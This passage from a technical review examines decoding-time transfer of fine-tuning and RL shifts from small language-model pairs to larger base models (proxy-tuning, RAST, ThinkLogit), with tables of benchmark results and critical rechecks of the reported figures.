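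Results were worse for code, where the shift came from Code Llama, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with further training on code. Adding this shift to the 13-billion-parameter base model raised the share of HumanEval problems solved within ten attempts from 33.7% to 65.7%, but the small code model alone solved 68.9%. The steered 70-billion-parameter model solved 70.7%, compared with 89.2% for the 70-billion-parameter code model. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, both steered models did worse than the small code model.

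The large code models were much better than the small one, so size helped when the large model was itself trained on code. This counts against Liu and colleagues' suggestion that more general pretraining doesn't help a model that has already specialised. The more likely explanation is that the large models learned things from the code that were missing from the small model's shift.

Supervised fine-tuning on a single task transferred better. The shift from a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on GSM's training problems raised the 70-billion-parameter base model's accuracy from 9.6% to 53.9%, which is 76% of the way to the 67.9% reached by fine-tuning the larger model directly. Over 99% of the steered model's answers also put the final answer after four hash signs, as the training solutions do, so a transferred shift can make a large model write tokens it would otherwise hardly ever use.

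A steered model can also beat the directly tuned one. On TruthfulQA, 92.3% of the steered 70-billion-parameter model's written answers were true, compared with 85.8% for the chat model, and they were almost as informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage its knowledge, and that steering avoids this. When they raised the transfer strength from 0.2 to 2, answers became steadily more truthful but were most informative at 0.4, probably because a stronger shift makes the model refuse more questions.

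They also steered GPT-3.5, a commercial model for which they could see only the five most likely next tokens. The source pair was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 before and after training on recent news articles. GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice questions about current events rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the small trained model scored only 37.2%. The gain is small, but it shows that a source pair can help a target that is much better than either model in the pair.

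### Which tokens the shift changes

Liu and colleagues compared the 13-billion-parameter base model's predictions with and without the shift, on text written by the steered model. The shift changed the top-ranked token at 13.5% of positions on GSM, 17.3% on AlpacaFarm, 18.0% on TruthfulQA and 24.6% on ToxiGen. Ouyang and colleagues' path coverage rates imply that RL for mathematics changed 4% to 5% of positions. Turning a base model into a chat model evidently changes much more of its text, so whether a chat shift transfers is only indirect evidence about the sparser shifts from RL.

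In the GSM solutions, the shift raised the chosen token's probability by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 to the right, where it writes the result. Liu and colleagues conclude that the shift contributes more to reasoning than to facts. They may be right, but a base model is usually more certain of a calculation's result than of which calculation to do, which leaves less room for an increase on the right. On TruthfulQA, the words whose probability rose most came from stock phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth".

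The changes were most frequent at the start of an answer, as they are with RL, but applying the shift to only the first few tokens didn't work well because the base model soon went back to repeating itself. Wang and colleagues got much better results with two-token openings, perhaps because Llama 2, unlike their model, hadn't learned a reasoning habit in pretraining that an opening could trigger.

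Liu and colleagues did not check whether the 13-billion-parameter chat model differs from its base model at the same tokens, though the models needed for this check were available.

### Later tests

In *On Giant's Shoulders*, Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested how much the size of the source pair matters. They applied proxy-tuning to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on five tests, using shifts that came mostly from supervised fine-tuning. The model averaged 29.9 by itself and 47.8 when fine-tuned directly. A 7-billion-parameter source pair raised its average to 44.4, closing 81% of the gap, but a 1.1-billion-parameter pair raised it only to 31.7, closing 10%.

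The small pair substantially lowered the target's scores on some tests. Its TruthfulQA score fell from 46.1 to 31.5, close to the small model's own 29.0, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 51.3 to 39.9. Size may not fully explain these drops, since the 1.1-billion model, TinyLlama, comes from a separate project and was pretrained differently.

Fan and colleagues then chose a new transfer strength at every token, so that the target's distribution moved as far, in KL divergence, as the small model's had. This also assumes size-invariance, but of the change in probabilities instead of logits. The method raised the averages to 46.1 with the 7-billion pair and 34.9 with the 1.1-billion pair. They write in the abstract that it closes 96.4% of the gap, but that figure is the ratio of 46.1 to 47.8, and the share of the gap closed is 90%. With the 1.1-billion pair, TruthfulQA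 and MMLU still scored below the untouched target, so adjusting the transfer strength did not fix a shift in the wrong direction.

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared emulated fine-tuning with a search method that uses the same source pair. The large model writes several versions of the next few words, and the method uses the pair's log-ratio to choose which to keep. Emulated fine-tuning worked best for making film reviews more positive, provided its strength was well chosen. The search was clearly better for summaries, which depend on more than single word choices. It was also better when the target was already a chat model. In those tests, emulated fine-tuning mostly produced results between those of the small and large models, with little or no improvement on the large one, while the search raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo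 from 34.4% to 37.9%.

These results fit the theory that the source pair's ratio is more reliable for longer stretches of text than for single tokens. If so, some failures of the combination rule come from applying the shift one token at a time, and another method could get better results from the same pair.

The rule can also help across model families. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, the Llama model steered by the small OLMo pair consistently beat both the unsteered Llama and the small tuned model.

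### Speeding up decoding with drafted tokens

Liu and colleagues found that running the three models one after another took about 2.4 times as long as running a directly tuned model with 13 billion parameters, and about 1.5 times as long as running one with 70 billion. Running the three at the same time on separate processors removed most of the delay but needed more hardware.

Mitchell and colleagues reduced the cost with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check:

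1. The small chat model writes a block of several tokens by itself.
2. The large and small base models each process the whole block in one pass, which takes much less time than a separate pass for each token.
3. The system computes the combined distribution at every position and keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that the combination would not have picked.
4. It replaces that token with the combination's own choice, and the small model drafts the next block from there.

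The output is the same as without drafting. With Llama 2 on ELI5 questions, drafting in blocks of eight tokens made generation about 2.5 times as fast, raising it from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second. The 70-billion-parameter chat model generated 9.3 tokens per second without drafting. Longer blocks were slower because the system discarded more of the draft. Drafting speeds up generation because the small chat model and the combination agree on most tokens, so it should help less for a source pair whose text differs more from the target's.

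*Fast Large Language Model Collaborative Decoding via Speculation* (2025) extends drafting to any combination of two models and proves that the tokens still follow the combined distribution exactly. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* that when a system subtracts one model's predictions from another's, the drafting model should imitate only the main model and leave the subtraction to the checking step. A drafter trained to anticipate the subtraction did no better, because the correction was usually smaller than the drafter's own errors. With a very light drafter, decoding was 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast on average. One of their pairs was Llama 3.1 8B before and after fine-tuning, but they used it to amplify that model's own shift, so the speed-up for a larger target could differ.

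## Adding a small model's RL shift to a larger base model

Most of those chat models were trained with supervised fine-tuning, alone or combined with RL from human feedback. *RAST* (Ouyang et al., NeurIPS 2025) applies the same arithmetic to models whose only training after pretraining was RL with verifiable rewards. Its main experiments use source pairs and targets of several sizes from one model family, and each target also has a version trained directly with RL. This makes *RAST* the most direct test of size-invariance at decoding time.

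### How RAST chooses a token

RAST uses the combination rule unchanged. At every token, it adds the small pair's shift, multiplied by λ, to the target's logits. It then applies softmax, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities total at least 95%, and samples one of them.

Here is one step with a vocabulary of three words and invented numbers. The large model has just solved an equation and could go on with "so", "check" or "the".

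| | "so" | "check" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model's logits | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Small base model's logits | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Small RL model's logits | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| RL shift | −0.5 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| Combined logits at λ = 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Probability without the shift | 74% | 16% | 10% |
| Probability with the shift | 25% | 69% | 6% |

The large model would probably have written "so", and now it will probably write "check". "The" becomes less likely although its shift is zero, because the three probabilities must sum to 1. At λ = 0.5, "so" would have a probability of 51% and "check" 40%. Greedy decoding would still pick "so", but sampling would often pick "check".

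The same shift has much less effect where the large model already gives one token nearly all the probability. If its logits had been 6, 0 and 0, the shift would have lowered the probability of "so" only from 99.5% to 97%. This partly protects the output from the small models' errors where the large model gives the correct answer a high probability, such as the result of a calculation.

### The models and tests

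Ouyang and colleagues used Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5 billion (1.5B), 7B, 14B and 32B parameters. The RL-trained versions came from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, which trained all four on the same roughly 8,000 problems from the harder levels of MATH, a large collection of competition problems.

The KL penalty coefficient used in training was 0.0001 for models up to 14B but 0.001 for the 32B model. In theory, a penalty ten times as strong makes the shift of a whole answer a tenth as large at the optimum. Short runs like these probably stop well before the optimum, so the effect of the stronger penalty may be much smaller, but the difference still makes the 32B model a slightly unfair standard for the smaller pairs.

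The evaluation used six mathematics tests. GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school word problems, MATH500 has 500 competition problems held out from MATH, Minerva has 272 undergraduate problems in science and mathematics, and OlympiadBench has 675 olympiad-level problems. The other two are American competitions for school students, the 2023 AMC with 40 problems and the harder 2024 AIME with 30. Each system with a shift and each model trained directly with RL answered every problem 32 times, and the scores are averages over those runs. The transfer strength was 1 throughout.

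The main measure is the recovery rate, the share of the gain from direct RL that the shift achieves.

### Recovery rates by size

The table gives the accuracies for the 32B target. The last column shows how well the 14B RL model does by itself.

| Test | 32B base | With 1.5B shift | With 7B shift | With 14B shift | 32B after direct RL | 14B after RL, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 68.6% | 73.7% | 79.0% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
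| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 12.5% | 16.4% | 18.3% | 27.6% | 14.4% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5% | 54.7% | 58.4% | 65.2% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| Minerva | 21.0% | 25.1% | 32.0% | 34.2% | 33.6% | 32.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 33.1% | 36.7% | 41.7% | 43.5% | 44.9% | 42.9% |
| GSM8K | 93.1% | 93.3% | 94.4% | 95.3% | 95.7% | 94.6% |

Every shift helped on every test, and the larger source pairs helped more. The same was true at 7B and 14B. Averaging the recovery rates over the six tests gives a grid:

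| Source pair | 7B target | 14B target | 32B target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45% | 37% | 27% |
| 7B | | 84% | 63% |
| 14B | | | 85% |

The table's average recovery rate for the 1.5B shift with the 32B target is 27%, but the published rates would give 36%. The difference comes from Minerva, where Ouyang and colleagues report a recovery rate of 84.1%, although their own accuracies of 21.0%, 25.1% and 33.6% give 32.5%. Using the reported rate would hide most of the decline between the 14B and 32B targets.

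No cell in the table is close to 100%. If RL produced exactly the same shift at every size, they all would be, because the combined model would be identical to the RL-trained target. Recovery falls as the target grows and as the source shrinks. A source model about half the target's size recovers about 85%, and one about a twentieth of its size recovers about 25%.

The ratio of model sizes doesn't fully explain how much is recovered. Recovery is 63% from 7B to 32B but 45% from 1.5B to 7B, although the ratio is about the same. The 1.5B pair seems to be an especially poor source.

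Averaging percentages gives GSM8K, where direct RL adds only 2.6 points at 32B, as much weight as AIME, where it adds 24.3. Dividing the total points gained on all six tests by the total that direct RL gained avoids this and shows the same pattern. By this measure, the 1.5B shift recovers 43%, 37% and 30% of the gain at the three target sizes, the 7B shift recovers 85% and 62%, and the 14B shift recovers 81%.

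When the source pair stays the same, the grid shows that stronger base models are generally less receptive to the shift. Ouyang and colleagues write that stronger base models are generally more receptive. They compare the 32B target, which has a larger source pair available, with a 7B model that improves from 87.7% to 91.9% on GSM8K, but 91.9% is the 7B model's score after its own RL. They also notice that the 7B shift works better at 14B than at 32B, and they warn on their project page that a badly mismatched pair may hinder transfer.

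### Which problems benefit

On AIME, adding the 14B model's RL shift raised the 32B model's accuracy from 3.3% to 18.3%, while direct RL raised it to 27.6%. Ouyang and colleagues list the modest results on hard tests among their method's limitations. They suggest hard problems need abstract reasoning, long derivations or specialised tricks that a small model doesn't capture.

The theory of KL-penalised RL gives most reason to expect transfer on problems of medium difficulty, and the results only partly agree with it. When the 7B shift was added to the 32B model, recovery averaged 81% on MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, compared with 54% on AIME, the hardest test for these models, and 50% on GSM8K, the easiest. But recovery was lowest on the AMC, at 35%, even though that test is of medium difficulty for them.

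With the 14B target, the same shift had its highest recovery rate on AIME, at 123%. The 14B model scored 16.2% with the shift, compared with 14.4% after direct RL. The difference is about half a problem per run on a 30-problem test, so it may be due to chance.

The recovery rate on Minerva is also above 100%, since the 32B model scored 34.2% with the 14B shift and 33.6% after direct RL. This 0.6-point difference is weak evidence that transfer can beat direct RL. *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports 42.6% for the same RL-trained model, so some detail of the testing evidently changes the score by far more than 0.6 points. The two papers' Minerva scores also differ by 8 points for the 14B RL model and 13 for the 7B one, though their AIME scores agree closely.

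### Is the gain only from combining models?

A system that uses three models might do well for reasons unrelated to size-invariance. The small RL model is already good at mathematics, so a combination that mostly followed its predictions would look like a successful transfer. Averaging two models' predictions can also be more accurate than either model alone, because they make different mistakes.

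The small RL models account for much of the recovery. The 14B RL model alone is better than the 32B base model on every test, and its scores correspond to an average recovery rate of 65%, which transfer raises to 85%. The 7B RL model alone would recover 69% of the gap at 14B, and transfer raises that to 84%, a gain of only about one point of accuracy per test.

The contribution of transfer is clearer for the 7B pair and the 32B target. The 7B RL model alone would recover about 30%, compared with 63% for the combination. The 7B RL model does worse than the 32B base model on GSM8K, yet adding its shift improves the larger model.

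The 1.5B pair provides the strongest evidence that the larger model does more than imitate the smaller one. *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports that the 1.5B RL model scores 59.0% on MATH500, 35.0% on the AMC and 74.4% on GSM8K. The 32B base model alone scores between 9 and 19 points higher on each benchmark, yet adding the 1.5B shift still raises its scores. Averaging in the predictions of such a weak model would be more likely to lower them, so the gain must come mainly from the difference between the two small models. Experiments by Feng and colleagues support this, since a small model's shift improved students that were already stronger than that model, with no models combined during decoding.

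These comparisons don't show which part of the difference is useful. It could be better reasoning or a habit of answering in the expected format and then stopping. The paper has no control that uses a shift from unrelated training, and none that averages the target's predictions with the small RL model's.

### How the base models were tested

The systems with a shift and the RL-trained models sampled their answers, but the base models used greedy decoding. This affects the recovery rate because base models usually do worse when they sample. An occasional unlikely token can ruin a solution, and RL makes such tokens rarer.

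*SimpleRL-Zoo* tested the base models on AIME with both greedy decoding and sampling. The 32B model scored 10.0% with greedy decoding and 4.5% with sampling. *RAST* reports 3.3% for the 32B model with greedy decoding, which is one problem out of 30 instead of three. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, the 7B and 14B base models scored 0.3% and 3.4% with sampling, while *RAST* reports 6.7% for both.

With the sampled scores as the baseline, the AIME recovery rate hardly changes for the 14B shift at 32B (from 62% to 60%) but nearly doubles for the 1.5B shift at 7B (from 32% to 60%). Most tests have no sampled single-answer scores, but the base model's results are much lower when it samples several answers. On the AMC, the most common of four sampled answers from the 32B base model was right 36% of the time, compared with 52.5% for its greedy answer.

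So the greedy baseline probably makes most of the recovery rates too low. It also makes them harder to interpret, because a shift could recover much of a sampled model's deficit by suppressing stray tokens, without improving the reasoning. Sampling from the base model with a stricter cut-off would show how much of the gain comes from suppressing these tokens.

### Prompts and training problems

All three models read the same text, so they have to use the same prompt. The larger RL models were trained with a chat format that told them to put the final answer in a box. The 1.5B model was trained with a plain question followed by "Let's think step by step", because *SimpleRL-Zoo* found that complex prompts made training unstable for weaker models.

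Ouyang and colleagues contradict themselves about which prompt they used with the 1.5B pair. In a note to their results, they say that the prompt didn't match the pair's training and that this reduced the gains. In the appendix, they say they used the plain prompt, following the training. If the note is right, the source pair was working with an unfamiliar prompt, and if the appendix is right, the target had a different prompt from the one in the other experiments. Either could lower the results in the top row of the grid, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from the prompt, though the prompt can't explain the fall from 84% to 63% for the 7B shift.

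Some of the test problems also resemble those the source pairs learned from. MATH500 comes from the same collection as the training set, although *SimpleRL-Zoo* kept those 500 problems out of training. The 14B shift recovered 95% of the gap on MATH500, compared with 62% on AIME. However, it also recovered 88% on OlympiadBench and 85% on GSM8K, which these Qwen models did not train on. Similarity to the training problems may help transfer but isn't necessary for it.

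### How strong the shift has to be

Ouyang and colleagues also varied λ on MATH500. They apparently used the 32B target with the 14B pair, since the accuracy at λ = 1 matches the accuracy for that combination.

| Transfer strength | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70.5% |
| 0.2 | 78.1% |
| 0.3 | 80.6% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% |
| 1.0 | 80.7% |
| 1.5 | 80.1% |

They conclude that the method doesn't need careful tuning. Changing the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more or less random, also made little difference. With λ fixed at 0.5, accuracy stayed between 79.8% and 81.3% at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5.

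Accuracy is nearly constant for λ between 0.3 and 1.5, which is convenient in practice but makes accuracy a poor measure of the size of the shift. Adding a fifth of the small model's shift already takes the large model three quarters of the way from its greedy base score to its score after direct RL. The large model's own shift could be a third of the small model's, or 1.5 times as large, and λ = 1 would look equally successful. Good results at λ = 1 are therefore no evidence that RL shifts the logits by the same amount at both sizes.

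The λ sweep covers one pair of model sizes on a test where transfer already worked well. A sweep for the 1.5B pair, or on AIME, would have been more informative. If another λ greatly improved recovery there, the small model's shift would have the right direction but the wrong magnitude. If no λ did, the direction would also be wrong.

An experiment in the appendix suggests that direction is part of the problem. Ouyang and colleagues combined the 1.5B, 7B and 14B shifts and applied the result to the 32B model. They hoped that the small models had learned slightly different ways of reasoning and that combining them would be more reliable. Accuracy on MATH500 was about 75.6%, compared with 80.7% for the 14B shift alone and 79.0% for the 7B shift alone.

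The paper suggests that the shifts may be too similar for a combination to add anything. That would explain why combining them didn't help, but not why it lost five points, since the average of three nearly identical shifts would work about as well as any one of them. The paper doesn't give the weights. If the combination was a plain average, it contained a third of the 14B shift, and that third alone is enough to reach about 80.6%, so the other two shifts must have done some harm. If the shifts were added at full strength, the total may have been too strong. The mismatched prompt of the 1.5B pair could also be responsible for the loss.

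### Several attempts at each problem

Ouyang and colleagues also measured pass@k with the 14B shift and the 32B target. They drew k answers at random from each problem's 32 and averaged over ten draws.

| Test | Base, k = 4 | With shift, k = 4 | Direct RL, k = 4 | Base, k = 32 | With shift, k = 32 | Direct RL, k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.9% | 87.6% | 86.8% | 91.4% | 92.6% | 91.8% |
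| AIME 2024 | 14.0% | 27.7% | 39.7% | 43.3% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 60.0% | 83.3% | 85.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| Minerva | 33.6% | 39.5% | 39.7% | 51.8% | 48.9% | 46.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.2% | 55.6% | 56.3% | 65.8% | 68.3% | 67.4% |
| GSM8K | 96.9% | 97.1% | 97.0% | 99.4% | 98.3% | 97.9% |

The paper's claim that transfer equals or exceeds direct RL on every test holds at k = 32 but not at k = 4, where transfer is behind on four of the six tests and far behind on AIME. The differences at k = 32 are also small, and the five-point lead on the AMC amounts to two problems.

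Ouyang and colleagues suggest that combining several models makes the answers more varied. A simpler explanation may be that the shift makes only part of the change that direct RL would make, so the target keeps more of the base model's variety and gains less accuracy per attempt. This fits the results on Minerva and GSM8K, where coverage at k = 32 is highest for the base model, lower for the model with the shift, and lowest for the RL-trained model. A 32B model from partway through RL training would be a useful comparison, because it would also be partly changed but would involve no other models.

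When the most common of 32 answers counts as final, the larger model with the added shift falls well behind direct RL on two tests. It scores 26.7% on AIME, compared with 36.7% after direct RL, and 72.5% on the AMC, compared with 80.0%. It finds right answers to as many AIME problems as the directly trained model, but less consistently.

### Answer length and reasoning habits

If transfer reproduces the effects of RL, it should also change answer length in the same way. At 32B, direct RL made answers longer on MATH500, the AMC and GSM8K and shorter on the other three tests. The 14B and 7B shifts changed length in the same direction as direct RL on all six tests, and the 1.5B shift did so on five. This agreement is more informative than another gain in accuracy, because nobody selected the method for its effect on length. But the base answers came from greedy decoding, which can get stuck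 in repetition on hard problems, so the shorter answers on AIME may be partly due to the switch to sampling.

The shift didn't always change answer length the way direct RL did. On AIME, the 14B model's answers averaged 1,139 tokens before RL, 1,478 after it, and 2,092 with the 1.5B shift instead. At 7B, the same shift lengthened AIME answers from 1,766 tokens to 2,127, while direct RL shortened them to 1,411. With the 14B shift, the 32B model's answers were slightly shorter than the RL-trained model's on every test. A small, weak source pair can therefore make the target write much longer answers than direct RL would, without making it as accurate.

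Ouyang and colleagues believe that the shift carries habits such as checking and backtracking, because the target uses more of the words associated with them. *SimpleRL-Zoo* gives reason to doubt this inference. It used GPT-4o to look for reasoning habits in the answers and found that counting words is a poor substitute. In one run on a different model, the habits became much more common while the chosen words stayed rare.

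It also found that RL changed different habits in models of different sizes. The 0.5B and 1.5B Qwen2.5 models mainly learned to break a problem into steps, which they did four to five times as often after training. The 7B and 32B models had strong reasoning habits before RL, and these hardly changed. A shift from the 1.5B pair may therefore push the 32B model to do something it already does, which would help explain the low recovery rates. The difference between sizes also fits poorly with the idea that RL draws out the same habits in every model.

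### Llama models and code

Ouyang and colleagues repeated the mathematics tests with Llama 3.1, applying the shift from an 8B pair to a 70B target. There was no RL-trained 70B model, so one can't calculate a recovery rate. The last column gives the *SimpleRL-Zoo* scores for the small RL model.

| Test | 70B base | 70B with 8B shift | 8B after RL, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 26.2% | 33.1% | 23.0% |
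| AIME 2024 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 12.5% | 16.9% | 15.0% |
| Minerva | 10.3% | 12.6% | 9.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 5.9% | 7.1% | 5.3% |
| GSM8K | 56.1% | 82.2% | 79.2% |

The scores improved on all six tests and exceeded the small RL model's. The gain on GSM8K was by far the largest. The Llama source pair had trained on GSM8K's training problems and the easiest problems in MATH, so it had learned this kind of question. *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports that, early in training, base models that follow instructions poorly tend to ramble or fail to stop, and the shift may also have corrected this. The gain on AIME was less than one problem per run.

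For code, the shift came from a 7B model trained with RL on programming problems and was added to a 14B Qwen2.5 model built for very long texts. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.4% on HumanEval+ (about 5 more problems solved), from 69.6% to 76.5% on MBPP+ (about 26 more) and from 34.3% to 37.6% on LiveCodeBench (about 29 more).

Both systems used greedy decoding here, so the main doubt about the mathematics baselines doesn't apply. The results show that the shift helps with code too. The paper didn't test how close the shift comes to direct RL on the 14B model, or whether the 7B RL model would have done as well alone.

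Zhang and colleagues used the same arithmetic with a 1.5B reasoning model and a 32B target, but their small model was trained by distillation, so their results should not be grouped with those from RL-trained small models.

### What the method costs

Ouyang and colleagues estimate the graphics memory needed for transfer, including training the small model, and for direct RL:

| Target and source | Transfer | Direct RL on the target | Recovery rate |
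|---|---|---|---|
| 32B with 14B shift | 160 GB | 350 GB | 85% |
| 32B with 7B shift | 100 GB | 350 GB | 63% |
| 14B with 7B shift | 100 GB | 160 GB | 84% |

These memory figures are calculated, not measured. They include three copies of the model during GRPO training, one of them a critic, which predicts rewards. GRPO doesn't need a critic, and leaving it out would save about 64 GB of the 350 GB for a 32B model.

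Memory determines whether a team can do the training at all, but the estimates leave out computing time, including the extra computation for every answer. The 32B model with the 7B shift uses 46 billion parameters for each token. It averages 53.7% over the six tests, while the 14B RL model alone averages 53.5% with less than a third of the parameters. A team that could run RL on a 14B model would have little reason to combine the 32B model with a 7B pair.

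Adding the 14B shift to the 32B model gives 56.2%, an improvement on the 14B RL model, but it requires running 60 billion parameters per token. The paper doesn't compare this with taking the most common of about four answers from the 14B RL model, which would use the same amount of compute.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs a good small RL model, which can be expensive to train, and that a poor one may provide little benefit. Based on their results, the best source is the largest model a team can afford to train with RL, but using a larger source reduces the savings from transfer.

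## Transfer between models that were trained differently

In the *RAST* experiments, the source pair and the target came from one family and differed mainly in size. A team that can't afford RL even on a small model would have to use a published RL-trained model, whose training will usually also differ from the target's. Zhang and colleagues test several such combinations in their paper on logit arithmetic. Their method, ThinkLogit, uses the ordinary combination rule with a transfer strength of 1.

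### A source that learned by distillation

DeepSeek made the main source model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, by supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 800,000 long solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. This fine-tuning only trained the small model to imitate R1's text. Unlike RL, imitation can teach a model solutions it would never have produced itself.

The target is Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the average accuracy over eight answers per problem. The last column is for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained on the same 800,000 solutions. GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions with four options each.

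| Test | 1.5B source alone | 32B target alone | Target with shift | 32B after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2% | 14.6% | 22.5% | 45.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 35.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2% | 57.2% | 62.2% | 76.9% |
| MATH500, hardest level | 47.5% | 44.7% | 55.3% | 72.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.9% | 36.9% | 41.8% | 55.6% |
| LiveCodeBench, 200 problems | 36.2% | 48.3% | 54.1% | 75.4% |
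| Average | 33.1% | 35.0% | 42.5% | 60.2% |

The rise from 35.0% to 42.5% is the 21.5% relative gain that Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract. It shows that a shift can help a target about 21 times the size of the source, though it is not evidence about RL. On GPQA and LiveCodeBench, the small model is much worse than the target, but its shift still adds five or six points, so the target is not just copying the small model's answers. On AIME 2025, the target may just be copying them, since the combination scores about the same as the small model alone.

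The shift also makes answers much longer. In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, Zhang and colleagues report that the average AMC answer grew from 835 tokens to 4,343. Length alone doesn't explain the gain in accuracy. When they made the target model continue by adding "Wait" each time it was about to stop, its answers averaged 7,990 tokens and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.1%.

Training the target directly works far better than the shift. The shift closes 30% of the gap to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 45% of the gap to s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that learned from only 1,000 examples and averages 51.7%. In a version from autumn 2025, Zhang and colleagues put the second figure at 77% for an improved form of the method. But they gave the average for s1.1-32B as 44.5%, when their own five scores for it average 50.5%. Correcting this lowers the 77% to about 51%. Since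 1,000 examples are easy to get, the shift is mainly useful to people whose hardware can't train a 32-billion-parameter model, which Zhang and colleagues estimate takes eight 80 GB processors.

### A larger source

Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter source with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raised the target's accuracy from 22.5% to 35.8% on AIME 2024 and from 62.2% to 69.9% on the AMC. The smaller source closed 25% of the gap between the target's original accuracy and that of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on both tests, while the larger source closed 68% on AIME and 64% on the AMC.

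These rates are close to the 27% and 63% that *RAST* achieved with RL-trained pairs of the same sizes. The tests and the targets' own training differ, so the match may be partly coincidence. Still, it suggests that weaker transfer from smaller sources is not specific to RL.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shift carries the source model's particular reasoning abilities, not just a general style. But they don't report how the 7-billion-parameter model scores alone. If it already scores 36% on AIME, the 32-billion-parameter model contributes nothing on that benchmark.

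### Sources that learned by RL

Zhang and colleagues also tried two 1.5-billion-parameter sources trained with RL. One-Shot-RLVR-1.5B is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after GRPO on two problems, and its target was again Qwen2.5-32B. DeepScaleR-1.5B is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B after RL, and its target was R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, the source pair and the target had already been through distillation, so the subtraction leaves only the effect of RL.

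| Source | Test | Source alone | Target alone | Target with shift | Gain (points) | Standard error of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Shot-RLVR | AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 14.6% | 17.5% | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| One-Shot-RLVR | AIME 2025 | 7.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| DeepScaleR | AIME 2024 | 30.0% | 45.8% | 47.5% | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| DeepScaleR | AIME 2025 | 23.8% | 35.0% | 37.9% | 2.9 | 4.4 |

The last column is not in the paper, but it is easy to estimate. Each test has 30 problems with eight answers each, or 240 answers. If every answer were an independent draw with probability p of being right, the standard error of the measured accuracy would be

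√(p(1 − p) / 240)

which is 2.3 points at 14.6% and 2.5 points at 17.5%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 3.3 points. The gain of 2.9 points, which is seven more right answers out of 240, is smaller than that. By the usual rule of thumb, a gain has to be twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. That would be nearly 7 points for Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024 and about 9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

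The formula is approximate. Some problems are so hard that all eight answers fail every time, so repeated runs on the same 30 problems would vary less than the formula implies. But 30 problems are a small sample of all the problems one might care about, which adds uncertainty that the formula leaves out.

All four gains are positive, which is some evidence of a real effect. Together they add 25 right answers out of 960, an average gain of 2.6 points with a standard error of 1.9. That is consistent with no effect and with a gain of about six points. For comparison, the 21-point gain from the distilled 7-billion-parameter source is more than five times its standard error.

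Even if the gains are real, little of the second source's improvement transferred. RL had raised the small distilled model's AIME 2024 score from 16.2% to 30.0%, a gain of 13.8 points, but the transfer raised the large model's score by 1.7 points. Neither target was trained directly with the same RL, so we can't tell how much of the possible gain the transfer achieved.

The best evidence for RL transfer in this work appears only in the first version of the paper. Zhang and colleagues also tested One-Shot-RLVR there on 262 of the harder MATH500 problems, with one answer per problem, and accuracy rose from 50.8% to 61.1%, or about 2.4 standard errors. On the AMC, the same shift left accuracy unchanged at 57.2%, and the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 90% to 85%. RL on two problems can hardly have taught the source much mathematics, so most of its shift is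 probably general habits of finishing and formatting an answer.

*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes et al., 2026) gives some evidence that RL and supervised training shift models in different ways. The study compared trained models with their base models on failed solutions and sorted the problems into four patterns of disagreement. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO, 487 of 500 problems fell into one pattern, while models with supervised fine-tuning showed different patterns on different tasks. A simple classifier using these patterns told the two kinds of training apart in 12 of 14 cases. Both errors were for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which it labelled as supervised. The paper counts that model as RL-trained, but it learned by imitation, so the classifier was arguably right. The remaining RL cases all come from a single model, which is too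 few to generalise from.

### Different families and vocabularies

When the target has a different vocabulary, Zhang and colleagues match each token to the token in the other vocabulary with the closest spelling, measured by the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. They do this once, before generating any text, so it doesn't slow down decoding.

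With this matching, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B improved the MATH500 scores of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct and EXAONE-3.5-32B-Instruct. The largest gain was 25.9 points, for EXAONE. All three targets had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so they differed from the source in much more than their vocabularies.

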